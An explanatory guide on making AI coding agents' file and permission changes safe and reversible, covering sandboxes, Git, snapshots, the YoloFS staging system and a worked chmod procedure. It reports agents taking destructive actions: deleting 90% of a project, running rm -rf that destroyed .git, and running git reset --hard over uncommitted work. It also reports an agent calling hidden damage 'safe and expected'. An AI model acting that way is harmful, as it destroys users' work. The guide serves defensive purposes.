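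Changing the limits during a task can be awkward too. Docker and bubblewrap set which files the agent can see when the sandbox launches, so adding a folder may require a restart. A process under Landlock can tighten its limits but never loosen them. When a command fails, harnesses therefore often offer to rerun it without a sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off.

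Turning off a protection to avoid an inconvenience can cause a worse problem. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Ana can usually make one more folder writable, such as a build tool's cache, which exposes much less than full access mode does. Codex has a setting for extra writable folders, and Claude Code has `allowWrite`.

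### When the boundary is in the wrong place

A sandbox can work as designed and still allow writes to the wrong folder. If Ana starts the agent in her home directory, the home directory becomes the project, and the agent can write to most of it. She should check the starting folder before each session, especially if she opens the harness from a new terminal.

A bug in the harness can also make the wrong folder writable. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Codex 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a folder chosen by the model as the writable area, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started. Version 0.39.0 fixed the bug.

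Sometimes the sandbox doesn't start, so there's no boundary. Ubuntu 24.04 and later can stop bubblewrap from creating the private environment it needs. For Codex, OpenAI suggests a command that lifts this restriction for every program. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code lift it only for bubblewrap, which is safer.

### Is a sandbox worth the trouble?

For most people, a sandbox is worth using despite its side effects. A sandbox that allows writes only to the project would have prevented many of the worst losses described earlier, including the deleted home directories. Codex's Windows sandbox had serious side effects for some users, but those users could remove the extra permission entries. Users who lost hundreds of gigabytes in full access mode often had nothing to restore from.

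For supervised work on macOS or Linux, the built-in sandbox is a sensible place to start if it passes the `chmod` test, because it takes little effort. Anthropic considers its shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work because it doesn't cover the file tools or MCP servers. For unattended work, a container or virtual machine is better, with only the project mounted and no administrator account inside. If the project would be hard to replace, the agent should work on a clone.

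## Can dry runs, snapshots and staging make an agent's changes reversible?

If an agent works on a clone, the user can throw the result away. Some methods offer similar protection for the user's own files. A dry run lists what a command would change without making the changes, a snapshot saves an earlier state of the files, and staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. These methods work better for edits and deletions than for permissions. Most permission tools have no dry run, Git doesn't record who may read a file, and the published description of YoloFS, a staging system built for agents, doesn't cover `chmod`.

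### Which permission tools have a dry run

`chmod` has no preview option. Its `-c` option reports each change, according to Arch Linux's *CHMOD(1)*, but only as `chmod` makes it. Ubuntu's *chmod* lists no preview option either.

| Tool | Preview | What the preview shows |
|---|---|---|
| `chmod`, `chown` | None | |
| `setfacl` | `--test` | The ACL each file would have |
| `icacls`, `takeown` | None | |
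| PowerShell's `Set-Acl` | `-WhatIf` | The file or folder named in the command |

The output of `chmod -c` is still worth saving, because each line includes the old mode:

`mode of 'build/app.log' changed from 0644 (rw-r--r--) to 0777 (rwxrwxrwx)`

PowerShell's `-WhatIf` preview can understate a change. If Ana previews a new inheritable entry on a folder of 40,000 files, she sees the name of the folder but not the files that would inherit the entry. PowerShell scripts can also support `-WhatIf`, and the PowerShell commands inside them then usually preview their work too. But if the script calls `icacls`, that program actually runs, so it can change permissions even though Ana asked only for a preview.

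### How to list the files first

On Linux, `find` can stand in for the missing dry run. This command prints the mode, owner and path of everything that `chmod -R 777 build` would try to change:

`find -H build ! -type l -printf '%m %u %p\n'`

The `! -type l` part leaves out symbolic links because a recursive `chmod` skips any links it finds inside the folder. But if the starting folder, `build`, is itself a link to another folder, `chmod -R` follows the link and changes that folder. The `-H` option makes `find` follow the link too. Without `-H`, Ana would get an empty list and might conclude that the command was harmless.

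To count the files instead, she can replace the format with a single dot and count the dots:

`find -H build ! -type l -printf . | wc -c`

### What a preview can miss

A list of files is accurate only at the moment Ana makes it. If a build is still running, it may add more files a second later.

Scripts are harder to preview. `make -n` prints the commands that a build would run, so it might show `./fix-build.sh`, but not what that script would do. The script could download another script or start a background process that changes permissions an hour later. Some installers have their own dry-run option, but its author has to update the preview whenever the real installation changes, and a malicious package can avoid doing anything harmful during a preview.

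Dry runs therefore suit simple commands with a fixed path. For anything more complicated, the user needs a way to see the effects after the command runs and undo them.

### What Git can restore

A Git commit saves the contents of tracked files, but the only permission it records is whether each file is executable. It also leaves out files outside the repository and files that the project tells Git to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that the ignored files are often sensitive or very large.

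The agent can damage the history too, because Git keeps it in an ordinary folder, `.git`. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the top of a repository instead of from its build folder and destroyed `.git`, including more than 76 commits that the user hadn't uploaded. Codex's sandbox makes `.git` read-only partly for this reason.

Git commands can also destroy work. `git reset --hard` overwrites uncommitted edits, and `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track. Another user lost two days of uncommitted work when Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main`. Committing before each agent session prevents this, and pushing the commits to a server preserves them if the `.git` folder is deleted. The agent's login shouldn't be able to overwrite the history on the server.

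### What agents' own checkpoints save

Many harnesses can return files to an earlier point in the session. An April 2026 draft by Zhong and colleagues compared how six of them did this:

| Harness | Method | Could it restore a private file's mode after `chmod -R 777`? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code Copilot | Tracks changes made with built-in file tools | No, because `chmod` runs in the shell |
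| Gemini CLI, OpenCode | Keeps a separate Git repository | No, because Git saves only the executable setting |
| Codex | None | No |

The last column is inferred from the methods, and the harnesses may have changed since. In 22 of the 290 public reports, nobody had a record they could use to inspect or undo the agent's changes.

Checkpoints can also disappear along with the files. The Cursor agent that deleted 90% of a project then crashed and destroyed the checkpoints the user needed for recovery, according to the draft.

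### What filesystem snapshots save

Btrfs and ZFS, two filesystems used on Linux, can save the state of a whole section of a disk almost instantly. They don't copy the files. Instead, they keep the old data when something changes it. Apple's APFS and the shadow copies in Windows work in a similar way. All four save permissions along with contents, so they can restore what Git can't:

| Method | What it covers | Permissions and owners | Can the agent delete it? |
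|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Tracked files | Executable setting only | Yes, if it can write to `.git` |
| Btrfs snapshot | One subvolume | Saved, including ACLs | Usually only with root's rights |
| ZFS snapshot | One dataset | Saved, including ACLs | Only with root's rights or a right that root has granted |
| APFS snapshot | One volume | Saved, including ACLs | Time Machine's local snapshots usually expire after about a day anyway |
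| Windows shadow copy | One volume | Saved, including ACLs | Only with administrator rights |

Subvolumes and datasets are sections of a disk that an administrator sets up. A Btrfs snapshot of `/home` doesn't include other subvolumes nested inside `/home`, so Ana should check that her files are in the snapshot before relying on it. The snapshot also has to exist before the damage happens. An agent with passwordless `sudo` can delete the snapshots as easily as the files, so Ana still needs a copy on another disk.

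#### Why restoring a whole disk loses later work

Suppose a computer takes a snapshot at 09:00 and an agent runs `chmod -R 777 ~` at 09:40. Ana, the user, doesn't notice and spends the morning writing a report. At 13:00 SSH rejects her key. Returning the whole disk to its 09:00 state would fix the permissions, but it would also erase the report and everything else she or her programs had saved since then.

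The snapshot can't separate the agent's changes from Ana's because it records the state of the files, not who changed them. A hasty rollback does more damage on ZFS, because returning to an older snapshot also destroys the newer ones.

Ana should open the snapshot as a read-only folder and copy only the permissions from it, using the repair method described earlier, so that her report keeps its contents. Files she created after 09:00 aren't in the snapshot, so she has to check their permissions herself.

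### How staging works in YoloFS

Linux can already stage changes with OverlayFS, which shows programs an ordinary folder but writes every change to a separate upper layer. By default, changing a file's mode copies the whole file into that layer and changes the mode of the copy. A recursive `chmod` on a large home directory could therefore fill the disk, but the original files would keep their modes.

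OverlayFS is less suited to undoing one command out of many. Its upper layer holds the combined result of everything the agent has done, so saving a state after each command means adding another layer. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, it failed at about 50 snapshots. They built YoloFS, a research filesystem for Linux, to save any number of states without slowing ordinary work.

Here is what would happen if Ana asked an agent to fix a bug in `main.py` and package the project:

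1. The harness runs each command through YoloFS, which takes the place of the computer's whole file system for that command. The agent can see Ana's usual files, subject to the access rules she has set.
2. The agent edits `main.py`. YoloFS copies the file into a separate store as copy 1 and applies the edit there. An index in memory directs the agent to copy 1 whenever it opens `main.py`. Ana's own programs still open the original.
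3. YoloFS adds a line to a journal, recording that `main.py` now means copy 1. When the command ends, it adds a marker for snapshot 1.
4. The agent runs `make package`, which unexpectedly rewrites `main.py` and deletes `README.md`. Snapshot 1 still needs copy 1, so YoloFS puts the new contents in copy 2. It records the deletion in the journal and hides `README.md` from the agent, then marks snapshot 2.
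5. YoloFS shows the agent which files the command changed. The agent notices the missing file and returns to snapshot 1. To do this, YoloFS rebuilds the index from the journal.
6. Ana runs `yolo review` to see the remaining changes. She can accept them with `yolo commit`, discard them with `yolo abort` or leave them for later. The agent can't commit or abort them itself.

| After this step | The agent's `main.py` | The agent's `README.md` | Ana's real files |
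|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Copy 1 | Original | Unchanged |
| `make package` | Copy 2 | Deleted | Unchanged |
| Return to snapshot 1 | Copy 1 | Original | Unchanged |
| `yolo commit` | Copy 1 | Original | Copy 1 replaces `main.py` |

After a return to snapshot 1, copy 2 and its journal entries remain until Ana finishes the session. She can therefore see what `make package` did, and the agent can go forward again if going back was a mistake. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* contrasts this with rollback in ZFS, which discards that record.

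The kernel uses only the current index to find files, so old snapshots don't slow it down. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel's code, YoloFS ran as fast as ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. But YoloFS has to copy an existing file when the agent opens it for writing, so a small edit to a huge file can be slow and take a lot of space.

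#### What can go wrong at the commit

Ana may edit `main.py` herself while the agent has a staged copy of it. A commit replaces the real file with the agent's copy, and Zhong and colleagues describe no check for edits the user made in the meantime. They leave conflicts between sessions to other systems. Until someone tests this case, Ana should avoid editing the same files as the agent, or compare the two versions before she commits.

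YoloFS also preserves the original files only until the commit. If Ana accepts a bad change, she needs a backup like anyone else.

#### Does YoloFS stage permission changes?

The journal in YoloFS has entries for deletions, renames and files that YoloFS has put in the store. The full paper never mentions changes to modes, owners or ACLs, so it's unclear whether YoloFS can reverse them.

*Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999) explains that calls such as `chmod` go through the same kernel layer as opening a file. YoloFS sits in that path, so it must handle `chmod` somehow. It could copy the file into the store and change the copy's mode, which would be safe, or it could refuse the change. If it instead passed the change on to the real file, aborting the session wouldn't undo it.

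Developers of agent filesystems don't always handle `chmod` and `chown` from the start. ContextFS, from a storage research group at Tsinghua University, also offers snapshots, but both commands had been failing with a "function not implemented" error, so Xie (2026) added code for them in May 2026.

Ana can use an empty file to test how YoloFS handles permission changes. She sets its mode to 600, has the agent run `chmod 644` on it, and checks the mode from an ordinary terminal before she commits or aborts. If it's already 644, the change has bypassed the staging. If it's still 600, she should commit and check again, because a commit could also lose the new mode. She could also try an ordinary edit to a private file, because the paper doesn't specify whether the copy that replaces the original keeps its owner, mode and ACL.

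### Can an agent correct its own mistakes?

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on the 11 projects described earlier, in which a routine command also does hidden damage. They used Claude Code 2.1.45 with the model Sonnet 4.6. After each command, the model received a list of changed files but no instruction to look for damage.

The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks. When a code checker deleted two source files, for example, the model wrote that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletion. Without YoloFS, the same agent had caused damage in ten.

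In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes but thought they were part of the job:

| Task | Hidden damage | How the agent explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the project | Copied the source code to another folder, then deleted the original | Normal for a deployment |
| Install dependencies | Replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file | "Safe and expected" |
| Fix the configuration | Reset two settings files | Expected corrections |

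The agent caught the damage in two of the three tasks with a simple readable script and in two of the three with a compiled program, so being able to read the code made little difference. How clearly the result conflicted with the request mattered more. This is a bad sign for permission changes. If Ana asks an agent to fix an "access denied" error and it runs `chmod -R 777`, wider access looks like the result she wanted.

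The researchers count all 11 tasks as protected because the user could still reject the three remaining changes. But they didn't test whether real users would. The projects were also tiny, so a deleted file stood out. In a build that creates 20,000 files, both the agent and the user could miss a deletion.

### Does staging reduce the number of prompts?

A second experiment used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file. Some paths stayed inside the project, some led outside it, and some went through a symbolic link. A test program answered the approval prompts, always choosing "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again".

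| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| User actions per task, inside the project | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| User actions per task, outside it | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| User actions per task, through a link | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| User actions per task, overall | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

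YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions for Claude Code, almost entirely by removing prompts inside the project. It can allow changes there without asking because the user reviews them later. Codex needed just as few prompts without staging, since its sandbox already allows writes to the project.

The count covers only actions the agent needs in order to continue, so it leaves out the time a user spends on the final review. Claude Code has moved to auto mode since the test, so YoloFS would probably save fewer prompts today. None of the 112 tasks changes a file's permissions, although the test program could check permissions.

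YoloFS is evidence that staging can work, but most people can't use it yet. It supports only two versions of the Linux kernel, and the researchers have connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI but not to Codex.

### A safe permission change from start to finish

Ana can make a permission change reversible without a special filesystem if she saves the old permissions first. Suppose her project is in `/srv/app`, and a build running under another account can't write to its `build` folder. That account already belongs to the folder's group, so she only needs to give the group write permission.

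#### 1. Define the change

The change applies `g+rwX` to `/srv/app/build`. This lets the group read and write everything in the folder without making every file executable. Unlike 777, it leaves the permissions of the owner and other accounts unchanged.

Ana stops the agent and any running builds so that the files don't change while she works. She also looks for hard links, which could carry the change outside the folder:

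`find /srv/app/build -type f -links +1`

If this lists anything, she should deal with those files separately.

#### 2. Set a limit

She expects about 1,200 files and folders, so she decides to stop if there are more than 1,500. It's best to choose the limit before counting, because it's tempting to raise it afterwards.

#### 3. Count, save and apply

This Bash script checks the target, counts the files, saves their permissions to a USB stick and only then makes the change:

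```bash
set -euo pipefail
target=$(realpath -e /srv/app/build)
[ "$target" = /srv/app/build ]
count=$(find "$target" ! -type l -printf . | wc -c)
echo "$count files and folders"
[ "$count" -le 1500 ]
getfacl -R -p "$target" > /mnt/usb/before.acl
chmod -Rc g+rwX "$target" > /mnt/usb/changes.log
```

The first line makes the script stop at the first error. `realpath` gives the folder's real location, so the first test in square brackets stops the script if `build` is a link to somewhere else. The second test enforces the limit. If a mistake had pointed the script at Ana's home directory, which holds 100,000 files, either test would have stopped it.

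If the count is 1,214, the saved list should also have 1,214 entries. She can check this with `grep -c '^# file:' /mnt/usb/before.acl`, ideally before running the last line.

The agent shouldn't be able to write to the USB stick. Otherwise, another mistaken command could destroy the record along with the permissions.

#### 4. Compare

Ana saves the new permissions and looks for any difference that she didn't intend:

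```bash
getfacl -R -p /srv/app/build > /mnt/usb/after.acl
diff /mnt/usb/before.acl /mnt/usb/after.acl | grep '^[<>]' | grep -v 'group::'
```

The second command hides changes to the group's rights, so it should print nothing. If it prints a line for the owner or for other accounts, something else has changed. Files with extra ACL entries can also show a change to the mask, and she should check those one by one. She then runs the build to confirm that the change solved the problem.

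#### 5. Restore if necessary

If the build still fails, the permissions weren't the cause, and Ana should put them back before trying something else:

`setfacl --restore=/mnt/usb/before.acl`

Without this step, an agent that tries one fix after another can leave unnecessary access in place from several attempts. Ana should also repeat the comparison after the restore to catch any files created after the list was saved.

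#### The same steps on Windows

On Windows, Ana can count the files in PowerShell:

`(Get-ChildItem C:\Projects\app\build -Recurse -Force | Measure-Object).Count`

She saves the ACLs with `icacls /save`, then grants the group an inheritable entry only on the top folder, so she can undo the change later by removing that one entry. Afterwards, she checks for damaged ACLs with `icacls C:\Projects\app\build /verify /t`. According to Microsoft, this command finds ACLs with entries in the wrong order or with a length that doesn't match their number of entries.

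### How a setup program could do the same

A setup program that creates accounts and adds permission entries can follow these steps too. Before it changes anything, it should show the user which accounts it will create, which folders it will change and how many files will inherit each entry. If the number of files is above a set limit, for instance because someone started the program at the top of a drive, it should stop and ask the user to confirm.

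It also needs to keep a record for its uninstaller:

| What to record | Why the uninstaller needs it |
|---|---|
| Each account and group, with its SID | To delete the right account, even if someone has renamed it |
| Each permission entry: folder, SID, rights and inheritance | To remove exactly what setup added |
| Whether the identity already had an entry there, and its rights | To avoid removing access that the user had granted earlier |
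| Any change of owner | To give the files back |
| Firewall rules and registry values, with their old values | To restore those settings |
| Whether each step finished | To clean up after an interrupted setup |

The program should write each line of the record before it makes the change and mark it as finished afterwards. If the computer loses power halfway through, the uninstaller can then check the unfinished steps. The record needn't be long, because one inheritable entry may apply to 40,000 files.

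When the user uninstalls the program, it should remove its own permission entries before the accounts, as in a manual clean-up, and list anything it couldn't remove. It shouldn't replace each folder's ACL with a copy saved before the installation, because that would undo any access the user has granted since then, for example to a colleague.

The record needs protection because an uninstaller usually runs with administrator rights, and an agent that could edit the record might cause the uninstaller to change permissions elsewhere. Ordinary accounts, including the sandbox's own, should have at most read access to the record.

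With a record like this, the people who found leftover Codex entries on their files could have removed those entries without guessing which SIDs were still in use.

### What none of these methods can undo

None of these methods can make a secret private again after an agent or another account has read it, so Ana still has to replace an exposed key.

YoloFS therefore treats reads differently from changes. A user can set a path to "ask", and when a command tries to read a file there, YoloFS pauses it and shows the path and the program's name. The user can allow or refuse access, once or from then on. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses it. Because the rule belongs to the path, it applies whether the file is read by `cat`, a Python script or a compiled program. But the user still has to recognise which files are sensitive.

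Staging also covers only the changes that go through it. If a command asks a service that's already running, such as the Docker daemon, to change a file, the change would probably bypass staging because the service runs outside it.

Restoring Ana's laptop to an earlier state doesn't undo what the agent did on other computers, such as deleting rows from a remote database, sending an email or pushing a commit to a shared server. The database needs its own backups, and the agent's login shouldn't be able to delete them. An email can't be recalled reliably, so the harness has to require approval before the agent sends one.
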